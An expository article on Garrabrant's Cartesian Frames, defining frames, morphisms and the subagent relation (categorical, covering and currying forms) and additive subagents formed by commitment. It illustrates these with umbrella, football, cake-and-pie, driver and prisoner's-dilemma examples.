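# Subagents in formal decision theory: how agents are composed, and how commitments make weaker successors

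## Options, environments and the two kinds of subagent

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among its options. Most formal work takes the agent and its options as given and ranks the options. A smaller literature studies when one agent is part of another, what the whole can do that the part cannot, and how an agent's options change when it makes a commitment or joins with others. In the loosest sense, a *subagent* is an agent that is a part or a remnant of a larger or stronger agent, called its *superagent*. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) gives the example of a company, which can be described as a single agent, as a set of departments such as sales and finance, or as individual people. A personal assistant may be a subagent of the sales department and of the company but not of the finance department.

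Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses "subagent" for two relations. A football player is a subagent of the team. A person who has promised not to do something is a subagent of her earlier self, because she now has fewer options.

It is far from obvious that these are the same relation. The player and the team exist at the same time, and her team-mates' choices are part of her environment, along with the pitch and the opposing side. The person who promised has the same environment as before, and the stronger agent no longer exists by the time the weaker one acts. The options differ as well. If two players can each go left or right, the team has four joint moves, but neither player can choose one of the four alone; by going left, a player only narrows the team's move to two possibilities. Every option that remains after a promise was already available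 before it. Garrabrant's names for the two cases reflect this difference in options. *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents*, the ninth post in the series that set out his theory, calls a subagent *additive* if it has fewer options than its superagent, as after a commitment, and *multiplicative* if its options are less refined, as a team member's are. Garrabrant and colleagues nonetheless bring both under one definition, and remark on how easily a notion suited to groups extends to a single agent before and after a commitment.

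Garrabrant began publishing the theory on the AI Alignment Forum in October 2020. In MIRI's *October 2020 Newsletter* (2020) he described it as reasoning like Judea Pearl's, applied to objects like those of game theory, with a motivation like Marcus Hutter's. Pearl is known for his work on causality. Hutter's model has an agent and an environment that exchange inputs and outputs, and the theory starts from Garrabrant's dissatisfaction with models of that sort. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* he complains that they treat the agent and the environment as primitives with a simple and stable relation between them, and that they assume one particular way of dividing the world into variables. The 2021 paper, written with the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild, presents a fragment of the theory to a philosophical audience.

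### Frames as matrices

Let W be a set of possible worlds. A *Cartesian frame* over W is a triple (A, E, ·), where A is the set of the agent's options, E is the set of the environment's options, and · is a function that maps each pair of options, a in A and e in E, to a world a·e. It is called a frame because it is one of many ways to divide the world into an agent and everything else, and Cartesian because, within the frame, the two sides are formally separate and the agent can choose freely from A.

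In the talk *Cartesian Frames*, which shares its title with the later paper, Garrabrant (2020) illustrates the definition with a choice about an umbrella. The agent either carries one (u) or does not (n), and independently there is either rain (r) or sun (s). The four possible worlds are ur, us, nr and ns.

| | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| u | ur | us |
| n | nr | ns |

Each row is an option of the agent. A row can stand for any way the agent can choose to be, including a whole policy, so Garrabrant avoids calling the rows "actions". Each column is a possible state of everything outside the agent, which can include other agents and their actions. Each entry is a complete possible world. The *image* of a frame is the set of worlds that appear in its matrix, here all four.

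The image can be smaller than W. Suppose that W also contains a fifth world, m, in which a meteor strikes before the agent is even born. The matrix above is still a frame over this larger W, but m lies outside its image. To bring the meteor in, one adds a column:

| | r | s | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | ur | us | m |
| n | nr | ns | m |

A team and one of its players each have a frame with its own rows and columns, but the entries of both matrices come from the same five worlds, so the two can be compared. A frame whose agent was the weather would also use these five worlds.

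The triple contains no order of time. Nothing in it fixes whether the agent chooses before or after the weather settles, and an agent that can look out of the window first simply has more rows:

| | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| u | ur | us |
| n | nr | ns |
| u if and only if r | ur | ns |
| u if and only if s | nr | us |

Garrabrant derives the notion of an input from this pattern. An agent can observe whether the world lies in a set S if, for any two rows a₀ and a₁, there is a row whose outcomes match those of a₀ whenever they fall in S and those of a₁ whenever they fall outside it. If S is the set of rainy worlds, the agent in the two-row umbrella frame cannot observe S, because the matrix lacks the row (ur, ns), which would match u in the rain and n in the sun. The four-row frame contains this row and the rows required for all other pairs, so its agent can observe the weather.

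Frames also lack utilities. One can add them by applying a function from worlds to numbers to every entry, and two such functions turn the matrix into the normal form of a two-player game. But the theory covers only what an agent could do, not what it will or ought to do. The lack of probabilities over the columns is a larger gap. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that without them one cannot state within the framework that an agent maximises expected utility, and they leave the addition to future work. Any relation between agents defined on frames alone will therefore compare only their options, not what they want or expect.

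### Morphisms

To compare two frames one needs a map between them. A *morphism* from C = (A, E, ·) to D = (B, F, ⋆) is a pair of functions that run in opposite directions. The function g takes each option of C's agent to an option of D's agent, and h takes each option of D's environment to an option of C's environment. For every a in A and every f in F, the pair must satisfy

a·h(f) = g(a)⋆f.

The equation describes the agent of C playing against the environment of D. The agent picks a, and D's environment is in state f. Translating the agent's choice forward into g(a) gives a world in D, and translating the state backward into h(f) gives a world in C. A morphism is a translation for which these two worlds are always the same. *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* describes the agent of C as playing D's game while thinking that it is still playing its own.

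Let C be the three-column meteor frame and D the two-column umbrella frame. Let g leave u and n as they are, and let h send r to r and s to s. All four instances of the equation hold. For u and r, for example, both sides equal ur. There is no morphism from D to C, because h would have to send m to either r or s, and the equation would then require an entry in that column of the umbrella frame to equal m, which none does.

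Garrabrant reads a morphism from C to D as a sign that D's agent is at least as strong as C's. In the meteor example, D's agent is stronger because it faces fewer environments. In the morphism from the two-row umbrella frame to the four-row one, D's agent is stronger because it has more options. An agent can be stronger in one of these ways without being stronger in the other, as a small example from the same post shows. The default outcome is x, and the agent and the environment can get y only if both go along with it, as in a handshake.

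| | e₁ | e₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | y | x |
| a₂ | x | x |

Compare this with a frame that has one row, one column and the single entry x. There is a morphism from the larger frame to the smaller, in which h sends the only column to e₂, where every entry is x. There is also a morphism from the smaller frame to the larger, in which g sends the only row to a₂, where every entry is x. By this test each agent is at least as strong as the other, although only the larger frame's agent has any chance of y. The smaller frame is what remains if the environment is fixed at e₂ or if the agent commits to a₂. The existence of a morphism is therefore too weak a condition to identify subagents, and the definition of subagent will require more.

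A morphism from C to D and one from D to a third frame compose to give a morphism from C to the third frame, with the maps on agents composing forward and the maps on environments composing backward. Frames and their morphisms thus form a category in the mathematical sense. Cartesian frames are exactly *Chu spaces*, which mathematicians had already studied as a generalisation of matrices and of several algebraic structures, and which have close ties to linear logic. Garrabrant renamed them because he reads them as descriptions of agency, and that reading raises mathematical questions of its own.

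### Transposing a frame and deleting duplicates

Every frame has a *dual*, which one gets by exchanging the agent and the environment. The dual of C = (A, E, ·) is C\* = (E, A, ⋆), where e⋆a is the same world as a·e. On the matrix this is transposition, and the umbrella frame becomes

| | u | n |
|---|---|---|
| r | ur | nr |
| s | us | ns |

The weather now takes the agent's role, and the person with the umbrella is part of its environment. Whether this makes sense depends on what the columns represent. If they represent the agent's uncertainty, transposing a frame swaps choice and ignorance, so the "could" in "I could take the umbrella" trades places with the "could" in "it could rain". *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* acknowledges that this may be strange but still treats the symmetry as interesting. Transposing causes no formal problems. A morphism (g, h) from C to D becomes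 a morphism (h, g) from D\* to C\*, so any fact about agents has a mirror image about environments.

A matrix may also contain more rows or columns than the situation calls for. Suppose someone splits sunny days into calm and windy ones, while the worlds in W do not record the wind:

| | r | s, calm | s, windy |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | ur | us | us |
| n | nr | ns | ns |

The last two columns are identical, and deleting one gives back the umbrella frame. Two frames are *biextensionally equivalent*, written C ≃ D, if deleting all duplicate rows and columns from each leaves the same matrix, up to relabelling. The definitions of subagent treat equivalent frames as interchangeable, so all that matters about an option is which world it leads to in each environment, not what it is called or how many names it has.

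It follows that the number of distinct options depends on how finely W describes the world. Garrabrant and colleagues have an example with snacks. The agent can ask for chocolate or not, and the environment may hold only oranges, only apples, oranges and chocolate, or apples and chocolate. If the worlds record which snack the agent gets, the frame has no duplicates:

| | oranges | apples | oranges, chocolate | apples, chocolate |
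|---|---|---|---|---|
| ask | orange | apple | chocolate | chocolate |
| don't ask | orange | apple | orange | apple |

Now let the worlds record only how much the agent enjoys the snack, with 2 for either fruit and 3 for chocolate. The rows become (2, 2, 3, 3) and (2, 2, 2, 2). The kind of fruit no longer matters, and four columns shrink to two:

| | fruit only | fruit and chocolate |
|---|---|---|
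| ask | 2 | 3 |
| don't ask | 2 | 2 |

### The agent that picks the world

One particular frame does much of the work in the definition of a subagent. Its symbol is ⊥, and it consists of the triple (W, {j}, ⋆), with w⋆j = w for every world w. The agent's options are the worlds themselves, and the environment has a single option, j, which changes nothing. Over the four umbrella worlds the matrix is one column:

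| | j |
|---|---|
| ur | ur |
| us | us |
| nr | nr |
| ns | ns |

The agent of ⊥ picks the world. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* presents such a column as the standpoint of a single agent made up of the umbrella-carrier and the weather, with nothing outside it. The column's transpose, a single row of four worlds, is the standpoint of a bystander who controls nothing.

Morphisms from a frame C to ⊥ correspond one-to-one to the columns of C. If C is the two-by-two umbrella frame, the function h must send j to one of the two columns, say r. The equation for morphisms then determines g, because g(a) = g(a)⋆j = a·h(j) = a·r, so g(u) = ur and g(n) = nr. If h sends j to s instead, then g(u) = us and g(n) = ns. There are therefore exactly two morphisms to ⊥, one for each state of the weather, and the same argument works for any frame. Each morphism holds the environment fixed, so that choosing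 an option amounts to choosing a world. Under the first definition of subagent, C is a subagent of D if every morphism from C to ⊥ can be written as a morphism from C to D followed by a morphism from D to ⊥.

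## One definition of subagent, stated three ways

Garrabrant published this first definition in *Subagents of Cartesian Frames*, the sixth post of his series, and writes C ◁ D when C is a subagent of D. In symbols, with φ₀ for the step from C to D and φ₁ for the step from D to ⊥, every morphism φ from C to ⊥ must have the form

φ = φ₁∘φ₀.

This *categorical definition* is usually shortened to "every morphism from C to ⊥ factors through D." It means that whenever C's agent picks a world against a fixed environment, we can redescribe that choice as picking an option for D's agent, and that option then determines the world.

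Garrabrant admits that the connection with subagents is hard to see at first. He gives two more definitions and proves that all three are equivalent. The categorical definition is the most elegant, the *covering definition* is the easiest to use, and the *currying definition* is the easiest to understand as a statement about agency. He also makes the philosophical claim that the player's relation to the team and the promiser's relation to her earlier self are primarily one concept, and he counts the simplicity of the categorical definition as partial support. The idea is older than the formalism. Early drafts of *Embedded Agency*, an earlier series of his, had two sections with "subagent" in their titles, one about keeping an agent's subsystems aligned with the whole and the other about delegating to a successor.

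### Covering the columns

Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆). Under the covering definition, C ◁ D if for every e in E there is an f in F and a morphism (g, h) from C to D such that h(f) = e. The morphisms from C to D must together reach every column of C.

If h(f) = e, the equation for morphisms gives a·e = g(a)⋆f for every option a. Column e of C then contains exactly the worlds that result when C's agent chooses an option a, g maps a to an option of D's agent, and D's environment is in state f. In every situation, the smaller agent's choice affects the world through what the larger agent does.

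With g held fixed, every other state f′ of D's environment must also have a matching column, h(f′), in C. For example, if C has a column in which a player's team-mates behave a certain way against one opponent, it must also have columns in which they behave that way against every other opponent the team might face.

This definition agrees with the categorical one because morphisms from a frame to ⊥ correspond one-to-one with the frame's columns. Let φ be the morphism from C to ⊥ that sends j, the only column of ⊥, to e, and let ψ be the morphism from D to ⊥ that sends j to f. For a morphism (g, h) from C to D, the composite ψ∘(g, h) sends j to f and then to h(f), so it equals φ exactly when h(f) = e. Every φ therefore factors through D exactly when every column e of C equals h(f) for some column f of D and some morphism (g, h) from C to D.

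### A game for the superagent's move

The currying definition uses a frame whose "worlds" are the options of D's agent. Let Z = (Y, X, ⋄) be such a frame, so that y⋄x is always an option in B. Such an option does not yet determine a world, because the state of D's environment also matters. The frame D°(Z) brings that state in. Its agent is Y, its environment is the set X × F of all pairs (x, f), and its entries are

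y•(x, f) = (y⋄x)⋆f.

Under the currying definition, C ◁ D if there is a frame Z over B such that C ≃ D°(Z). To play D°(Z), one first plays Z, which yields an option of D's agent, and then plays that option against f.

The name comes from currying, a standard device in logic and computer science that treats a function of two inputs as a function of the first input that returns a function of the second. Here an option b of D's agent can stand for the function that takes each f to b⋆f. The entries of Z are then functions that return a world when given an f.

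In Garrabrant's reading, C's agent plays a game, Z, whose outcome helps determine what D's agent does. Z may have one player or several, and its outcomes may not include all of D's options.

Take a team with two forwards, each of whom can go left or right, while the opponents either press or hold back. The team's frame D has the four rows LL, LR, RL and RR and two columns, and its entries are eight different worlds, such as "LL, press". For the first forward, Z is this frame:

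| | team-mate left | team-mate right |
|---|---|---|
| left | LL | LR |
| right | RL | RR |

The opponents do not appear in Z, and its entries are moves of the team. D°(Z) adds the opponents to the forward's environment:

| | left, press | left, hold | right, press | right, hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | LL, press | LL, hold | LR, press | LR, hold |
| right | RL, press | RL, hold | RR, press | RR, hold |

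Garrabrant calls Z the zoomed-in picture, in which the player interacts with the rest of the team. C is the zoomed-out picture, in which team-mates, rivals and referees all belong to one environment. Up to duplicates, C has one column for every combination of what the rest of the team might do and what the world outside the team might do.

For a promise, Z has a single column. Suppose the person who can look out of the window promises to decide about her umbrella without looking, which leaves her only the rows u and n. Z is then

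| | x |
|---|---|
| u | u |
| n | n |

and D°(Z) has the rows u and n and the columns (x, r) and (x, s). Apart from the labels, this is the original two-by-two umbrella frame. Because x is the only column of Z, pairing it with r and s leaves the environment as it was.

Garrabrant also compares Z to a nondeterministic function from A to B. The same choice by the forward can lead to different team moves, and X contains whatever determines which move results. Going from D to C means taking the perspective of A and moving X into the environment. After a promise, Z has only one column, so it is an ordinary function and there is nothing to move.

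### Building the game from morphisms

Suppose that C ◁ D under the covering definition. To satisfy the currying definition one has to produce a suitable Z, and the morphisms from C to D supply it. Let X be the set of all these morphisms, let A be the agent of Z, and let

a⋄(g, h) = g(a).

A column of D°(Z) is now a pair consisting of a morphism (g, h) and a state f. Its entry in row a is g(a)⋆f, which equals a·h(f), so the column is a copy of column h(f) of C. By the covering definition, every column of C has at least one such copy. The two frames have the same rows and differ only in how often they repeat a column, so C ≃ D°(Z).

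In this construction, each morphism describes one way the rest of D's agent might behave, as a rule that turns the smaller agent's choice into the larger agent's move. In the football example, there are two morphisms from the forward's frame to the team's, one for each direction the team-mate can run, so the construction returns the two-by-two Z above. The umbrella example has only one morphism, so the construction returns the single column.

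For the converse, suppose first that C is D°(Z) itself. For each x in X, let gₓ(y) = y⋄x and hₓ(f) = (x, f). Then (gₓ, hₓ) is a morphism from C to D, because y•(x, f) and gₓ(y)⋆f both equal (y⋄x)⋆f. This morphism reaches every column that begins with x, so together the morphisms for all x in X reach every column.

If C is only equivalent to D°(Z), its columns may repeat differently. Any column e of C has a counterpart in D°(Z), and some morphism to D reaches that counterpart. Translating this morphism back to C gives one that reaches either e or a duplicate of e. If it reaches a duplicate, we can redefine h at f alone so that h(f) = e, and the equation still holds because duplicate columns have the same entries. This completes the proof that the three definitions are equivalent.

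### The order among agents

Every frame is a subagent of itself, so the relation is *reflexive*. The identity morphism satisfies the covering definition because it leaves all rows and columns in place and so reaches every column. A reader of *Subagents of Cartesian Frames* proposed adding a line under the triangle, as in ≤, because the bare symbol suggests that the two agents must differ.

Equivalent frames are also subagents of each other. If C ≃ D, let Z be the frame with agent B and a single column x, where b⋄x = b. Then D°(Z) is D with relabelled columns, so C ≃ D°(Z).

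The relation is also *transitive*. Suppose that C₀ ◁ C₁ and C₁ ◁ C₂, and take any morphism φ from C₀ to ⊥. Since C₀ ◁ C₁, φ is a morphism from C₀ to C₁ followed by a morphism from C₁ to ⊥. Since C₁ ◁ C₂, the second morphism is itself a morphism from C₁ to C₂ followed by one from C₂ to ⊥. Composing the first two steps gives a morphism from C₀ to C₂, so φ factors through C₂. For example, if an assistant is a subagent of the sales department and the department is a subagent of the company, then the assistant is a subagent of the company.

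We can therefore replace either frame with an equivalent one. If C′ ≃ C, C ◁ D and D ≃ D′, then C′ ◁ C ◁ D ◁ D′, so C′ ◁ D′.

Unlike an ordering by size, the subagent relation is not *antisymmetric*. Two agents can be subagents of each other without being the same (biextensionally equivalent), even when their frames are very small.

### Cake, pie and Bob

Alice and Bob are going to have either cake (x) or pie (y), and Alice is in charge. She can choose cake, choose pie or leave the choice to Bob. Bob belongs to her environment, so the columns record what he would choose:

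| | e₁: Bob would choose cake | e₂: Bob would choose pie |
|---|---|---|
| cake | x | x |
| pie | y | y |
| leave it to Bob | x | y |

If one treats Alice and Bob as a single agent, their dealings with each other become internal deliberation, and the only remaining question is what the pair decides:

| | j |
|---|---|
| cake | x |
| pie | y |

Alice is a subagent of the pair under the covering definition, which requires a morphism for each of her two columns. For e₁, h sends j to e₁, and g sends "cake" to cake, "pie" to pie and "leave it to Bob" to cake. Alice's entries in column e₁ are x, y and x, which match the corresponding entries in column j. For e₂, h sends j to e₂, and g is the same except that it sends "leave it to Bob" to pie. Her entries are then x, y and y, which also match.

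The pair is also a subagent of Alice. The pair's frame has only the column j, so one morphism is enough. Let g send cake to Alice's "cake" and pie to her "pie", and let h send both e₁ and e₂ to j. Alice's first two rows are constant, so all four instances of the equation hold, and j is in the image of h. The two frames are therefore subagents of each other, but they are not equivalent, because neither has a duplicate row or column and their sizes differ.

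To interpret the second direction, suppose Alice promises not to leave the choice to Bob. The promise removes her third row, which makes the two remaining columns identical, and deleting one of them gives the frame of the pair. Alice is a subagent of the pair as one of its members, and the pair has the same frame as Alice after she makes this promise.

This is less paradoxical if one compares what each agent can guarantee. If (g, h) is a morphism from C to D and option a of C's agent guarantees that the world is in some set S, then g(a) gives D's agent the same guarantee, because every entry g(a)⋆f equals an entry a·h(f). If C has at least one column, C ◁ D implies that such a morphism exists, so a superagent can guarantee whatever its subagent can. So if C and D are subagents of each other and each has a column, their agents can guarantee exactly the same things. Alice can guarantee cake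 and can guarantee pie, and so can the pair. Her third option lets Bob's choice affect the result but gives her no new guarantee.

The example also shows that a remark in the 2021 paper is too strong. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the covering definition as equivalent to the existence of a single morphism whose h reaches every column of C. Alice is a subagent of the pair, but the pair's frame has one column and hers has two, so no single h can reach both of her columns. She needs one morphism for each thing Bob might do. The stronger condition holds for promises, where one morphism covers everything, but not for team members.

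A comment on *Subagents of Cartesian Frames* compares Garrabrant's definition with the *subobject*, the usual notion of a part in category theory. For Cartesian frames, C is a subobject of D if there is a morphism in which g never sends two options to the same option and h reaches every column of C. The commenter notes that this notion is stricter than Garrabrant's and includes the agent that has made a promise as a special case. It excludes Alice as a member of the pair, for the reason just given. Garrabrant's definition can cover teams because it departs from the standard notion.

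### Mixed strategies and infinite frames

Garrabrant writes C ⋈ D when C and D are subagents of each other. This equivalence relation is weaker than ≃, and he considers it less natural and less important. He has no simple description of when it holds, but the cake example reminds him of mixed strategies in game theory, in which a player chooses randomly between ordinary strategies. Alice's third row is a mixture of her first two, and Bob acts as a random bit that the environment cannot see.

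The analogy suggests a general recipe, which splits each column of any frame into two, one for each value of a hidden bit, and adds a row that follows one old row if the bit is 0 and another if it is 1. Applied to the frame of the pair, this gives Alice's frame. The old and new frames are always subagents of each other. Two morphisms go from the new frame to the old, one for each value of the bit, and each replaces the added row with the old row it follows at that value. A morphism from the old frame to the new keeps the old rows and lets h ignore the bit.

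Garrabrant informally conjectures that, for finite frames, C ⋈ D if and only if one can get from C to D by something akin to adding and deleting mixed strategies for the agent. Frames contain no probabilities, so "mixed" here refers only to the pattern of entries.

The conjecture is false for infinite frames, and Garrabrant's counterexample can be described as a guessing game. The agent names a positive whole number and the letter x or y. The environment holds either a number or no number. If the numbers match, the world is the letter the agent named. Otherwise, it is z.

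| | none | 1 | 2 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, x | z | x | z | … |
| 1, y | z | y | z | … |
| 2, x | z | z | x | … |
| 2, y | z | z | y | … |
| … | … | … | … | … |

If the agent commits not to take the top row, we get a second frame. It is not equivalent to the first, because column 1 now contains a y but no x, whereas every column of the first frame except "none" contains both. If the agent then commits not to take the new top row, "1, y", column 1 consists entirely of z. It duplicates the column "none", so we can delete it, which leaves the original game with every number shifted by one. The second frame is thus a subagent of the first, and the first, up to relabelling, is a subagent of the second.

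This example involves no mixed strategy, because the row "1, x" is the only one with an x in column 1, so no mixture of other rows could replace it. The agent gives up options twice and ends with a copy of what it had at the start, which is possible only with an infinite set of options. Garrabrant knows of no mutual subagents that seem fundamentally different from these examples, but he does not claim to understand the equivalence classes well.

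### Universal superagents and subagents

Every frame C is a subagent of ⊥, the frame whose agent can choose any world outright. This is because any morphism φ from C to ⊥ equals φ followed by the identity on ⊥, so it factors through ⊥.

For a set S of worlds, let ⊥(S) be the one-column frame whose agent can pick any world in S. Then C ◁ ⊥(S) exactly when every world in the matrix of C lies in S. If they all lie in S, then for each column e, letting g(a) = a·e and sending the only column of ⊥(S) to e satisfies the covering definition. Conversely, if C ◁ ⊥(S), the covering definition makes every entry a·e equal to some option g(a) of ⊥(S), which lies in S. Alice and Bob together have the frame ⊥(S) for S = {x, y}, so any agent whose situation can end only in cake or pie is a subagent of the pair, even an agent with no choice.

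This gives another way to say what an agent can observe. *Cartesian Frames Definitions*, a glossary to the series, defines the *product* C₀ & C₁ of two frames C₀ and C₁. The product's environment is in a state of either C₀ or C₁, and its agent chooses one option for each case. An agent can observe whether the world lies in S exactly if its frame is equivalent to a product C₀ & C₁, where C₀ is a subagent of ⊥(S) and C₁ is a subagent of the frame whose agent picks any world outside S. In the two-by-two umbrella frame, let C₀ be the rainy column and C₁ the sunny column. Their product has four rows and two columns and is the frame of the person who looks out of the window.

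Powerless agents can be subagents too. Let 1(S) be the frame with a single row that contains each world in S once. It represents a bystander who knows only that the world lies in S. An exchange in the comments on *Subagents of Cartesian Frames* establishes that 1(S) ◁ C exactly when every world in S still appears in C after deleting each row that contains a world outside S. In the two-by-two umbrella frame, the set {ur, us} passes this test because row u contains exactly those two worlds. The set {ur, us, nr} fails because row n, the only row containing nr, also contains ns and is deleted. The agent can guarantee that the world will lie in this larger set by taking the umbrella, but no option that gives the guarantee is compatible with nr.

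At the other extreme from ⊥ is ⊤, a frame with one option and no columns. There is no morphism from ⊤ to ⊥, because h would have to send j to a column of ⊤, and ⊤ has none. The categorical definition therefore holds vacuously, so ⊤ ◁ C for every frame C. The same is true of the frame *null*, which has no rows or columns. Null and ⊤ are therefore subagents of each other. They are not equivalent, because a morphism from ⊤ to null would have to send the one option of ⊤ to an option of null, and null has none.

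These cases show that ◁ differs from the rough test of strength by morphisms. Every frame has exactly one morphism to ⊤, so by that test the agent of ⊤ is at least as strong as any other. Yet ⊤ is a subagent of every frame that has a column, even though there is no morphism from ⊤ to any of them. Because ⊤ has no columns, there is no situation in which its agent acts and its choice has to pass through a larger agent.

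## Commitment as the removal of options

A commitment leaves an agent in the same environment with only some of its earlier options, and the *committing definition* in *Cartesian Frames Definitions* expresses this directly. C is an additive subagent of D, written C ◁₊ D, if there are sets X, Y and Z, with X ⊆ Y, and one function p from Y × Z to W such that

C ≃ (X, Z, p) and D ≃ (Y, Z, p),

where the first frame uses p only for the options in X. Y contains the options before the commitment and X those that remain. The two frames share the environment's options, Z, and because they also share p, a surviving option leads to the same world in each state of the environment as it did before.

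For example, a driver can take the seaside road, the highway or a country road. Her environment has three possible states, e₁, e₂ and e₃, and each entry is the trip's value to her.

| | e₁ | e₂ | e₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| country road | 6 | 6 | 6 |

She then rules out the country road:

| | e₁ | e₂ | e₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

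Here Y is the set of all three roads, X contains the seaside road and the highway, and Z contains the three states. By committing, she gives up the country road, which has a higher payoff than the highway in every column. She could guarantee a payoff of 6 before committing, but now she can guarantee at most 5.

If she had ruled out the seaside road instead, the remaining rows would be (5, 5, 5) and (6, 6, 6). Her outcome would no longer depend on the state of the environment, so the three columns would be identical and the frame could be reduced to a single column. The definition allows this because it requires equivalence rather than identity.

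Formally, a commitment only deletes rows, and its definition doesn't mention promises or time. Garrabrant points out that the word "precommitment" suggests deliberation at a particular moment, whereas deleting rows can represent other things too. A choice, for example, is a commitment that leaves one option. Once the driver has chosen the seaside road, her frame has only the row (1, 5, 7).

### One translation for every column

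In the general currying definition, C's agent plays a game whose outcomes are options of D's agent. We write M for this game, since Z now stands for a set of columns. C is an additive subagent of D exactly if C ≃ D°(M) for some M with a single column, such as the game for the umbrella promise.

To recover the committing definition, let X be the set of D's options that appear in M. Conversely, given X, we can build M by listing the options in X in one column.

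The categorical definition of an additive subagent uses nearly the same words as the general one, in a different order:

- C ◁ D if for every morphism φ from C to ⊥ there are morphisms φ₀ from C to D and φ₁ from D to ⊥ with φ = φ₁∘φ₀.
- C ◁₊ D if there is a single morphism φ₀ from C to D such that for every morphism φ from C to ⊥ there is a morphism φ₁ from D to ⊥ with φ *homotopic* to φ₁∘φ₀.

Two morphisms (g₀, h₀) and (g₁, h₁) between the same frames are homotopic if the mixed pair (g₀, h₁) is also a morphism. Each morphism from C to ⊥ picks out a column of C. If φ picks out column e and φ₁∘φ₀ picks out column e′, the two morphisms are homotopic exactly when a·e = a·e′ for every option a, that is, when the columns are duplicates. The second definition therefore requires a single morphism (g, h) from C to D whose h reaches every column of C or a duplicate of it.

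Swapping the quantifiers changes what the translation may depend on. Under the general definition, we choose φ₀ after seeing the column, so g may translate the same option differently in different columns, whereas the additive definition requires us to fix a single g before we know the column. The driver meets the additive definition because her seaside road is the same in all three states.

Alice, who could leave the choice between cake and pie to Bob, is not an additive subagent of the pair, because she needs a separate morphism for each thing Bob might choose. The pair, which has the same frame as Alice after she promises not to delegate, is an additive subagent of Alice. Each is therefore a subagent of the other in the general sense, but only the pair is an additive subagent.

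The definition requires only homotopy because requiring equality would wrongly exclude some equivalent frames. For example, the umbrella frame with separate columns for calm and windy sunshine is equivalent to the ordinary two-column version, so each should count as an additive subagent of the other, by a commitment that removes nothing. But a single h from two columns can reach at most two of the three. Homotopy lets the calm column be used in place of the windy one. The general definition avoids the problem because it can use a separate morphism for each copy of the sunshine column.

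An additive subagent of an additive subagent is also an additive subagent of the original agent. If the driver rules out the country road and then the seaside road, the result is the same as a single commitment to the highway. The surviving rows keep all their columns, so rows that differed before still differ, and each commitment that removes a distinct row leaves fewer distinct rows. Two agents with finitely many distinct options can therefore be additive subagents of each other only if their frames are equivalent. This can fail with infinitely many options, as in the infinite guessing game, where two commitments lead back to a copy of the original frame.

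### Sums, sub-sums and brothers

The name "additive" comes from the *sum* C ⊕ D of C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆), whose rows are all the options of both agents. Its columns are the pairs (e, f), and the entry in column (e, f) is a·e for an option a from A and b⋆f for an option b from B. The agent of the sum can choose which of two games to play. Garrabrant's example is Rebecca, who can choose among chess openings or put her plate down on the board and have lunch. Each column has to specify what the environment does in either game.

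One might expect to recover an agent from its possible commitments by adding them up. Garrabrant tests this on the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each either cooperate or defect. The entries are Alice's payoffs:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| defect | 3 | 1 |

If Alice commits to cooperating, her frame is the row (2, 0), and if she commits to defecting, it is (3, 1). The sum of these two frames has four columns instead of two:

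| | Bob always cooperates | Bob copies Alice | Bob does the opposite | Bob always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| defect | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The two middle columns make sense only if Bob can see Alice's move before he makes his own. In the ordinary dilemma he cannot, and Garrabrant calls such columns *spurious*. The operation ⊕ includes every combination because its inputs don't specify what Bob sees.

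A *sub-sum* of C and D is what remains of C ⊕ D after deleting some columns, provided that the rows from C still form a frame equivalent to C and the rows from D still form a frame equivalent to D. In the dilemma, the top row must still contain both 2 and 0, and the bottom row both 3 and 1. Of the sixteen ways to select from the four columns, seven meet this condition. One is Alice's actual frame. Another keeps only the two middle columns, where Bob always reacts to what Alice does. The choice among the seven depends on what Bob can observe, which the modeler has to specify.

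C is an additive subagent of D if and only if, for some frame C′, D is equivalent to a sub-sum of C and C′. Garrabrant calls C′ a *brother* of C in D. For a person who has promised to carry an umbrella, one brother is the counterfactual version of her who promised not to carry one. In the dilemma, the Alice who must cooperate and the Alice who must defect are brothers.

This agrees with the committing definition. If a commitment reduces the options from Y to X, the rows in Y but not in X form a brother. We recover D by pairing each column only with itself, so that the environment behaves the same way whether the agent's option comes from X or from the rest of Y. Conversely, the rows of a sub-sum come from C and its brother, and keeping only those from C is a commitment.

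The driver who has ruled out the country road has a brother, the driver who must take it. The brother's frame is a single row of three 6s, which is equivalent to a single entry. Pairing the first driver's three columns with the brother's one column gives exactly the original three-by-three matrix. This time the sum has no spurious columns to delete, because nothing the environment does makes any difference on the country road.

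An agent may have more than one brother. The driver who has ruled out only the seaside road is also a brother of the driver who has ruled out the country road. Together they have all three roads, and the repetition of the highway does not affect equivalence. Brothers need not have made exactly opposite commitments, as long as together they have every option of the original agent.

### Committing to options and to worlds

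Garrabrant also treats commitment as an operation on a frame. Given a set B of options, Commit(C, B) keeps the rows of C that belong to B and deletes the others. Commit(C, not B) does the reverse. The two frames are additive subagents of C and brothers of each other, and every row of C appears in exactly one of them.

One can also commit to a set S of worlds, which in *Cartesian Frames Definitions* means keeping exactly the options that guarantee S, the rows whose entries all lie in S. This definition applies to any frame over W, whatever its options are called, and equivalent frames remain equivalent after the commitment. The remaining rows correspond one-to-one to the morphisms from 1(S), the bystander's frame, to C. Each morphism picks a row b, and the morphism equation requires h(e) = b·e, which is possible for every e only if the whole row lies in S.

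Opposites behave less neatly for worlds than for options. Let S be the set {6, 7}, so that a commitment to S is a promise to do better than 5:

| | e₁ | e₂ | e₃ | entries in S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 | some |
| highway | 5 | 5 | 5 | none |
| country road | 6 | 6 | 6 | all |

Committing to S leaves the driver only the country road, and committing to the worlds outside S leaves her only the highway. Both commitments remove the seaside road, because it guarantees neither a result in S nor a result outside it. The original driver therefore has an option that neither of her committed selves retains.

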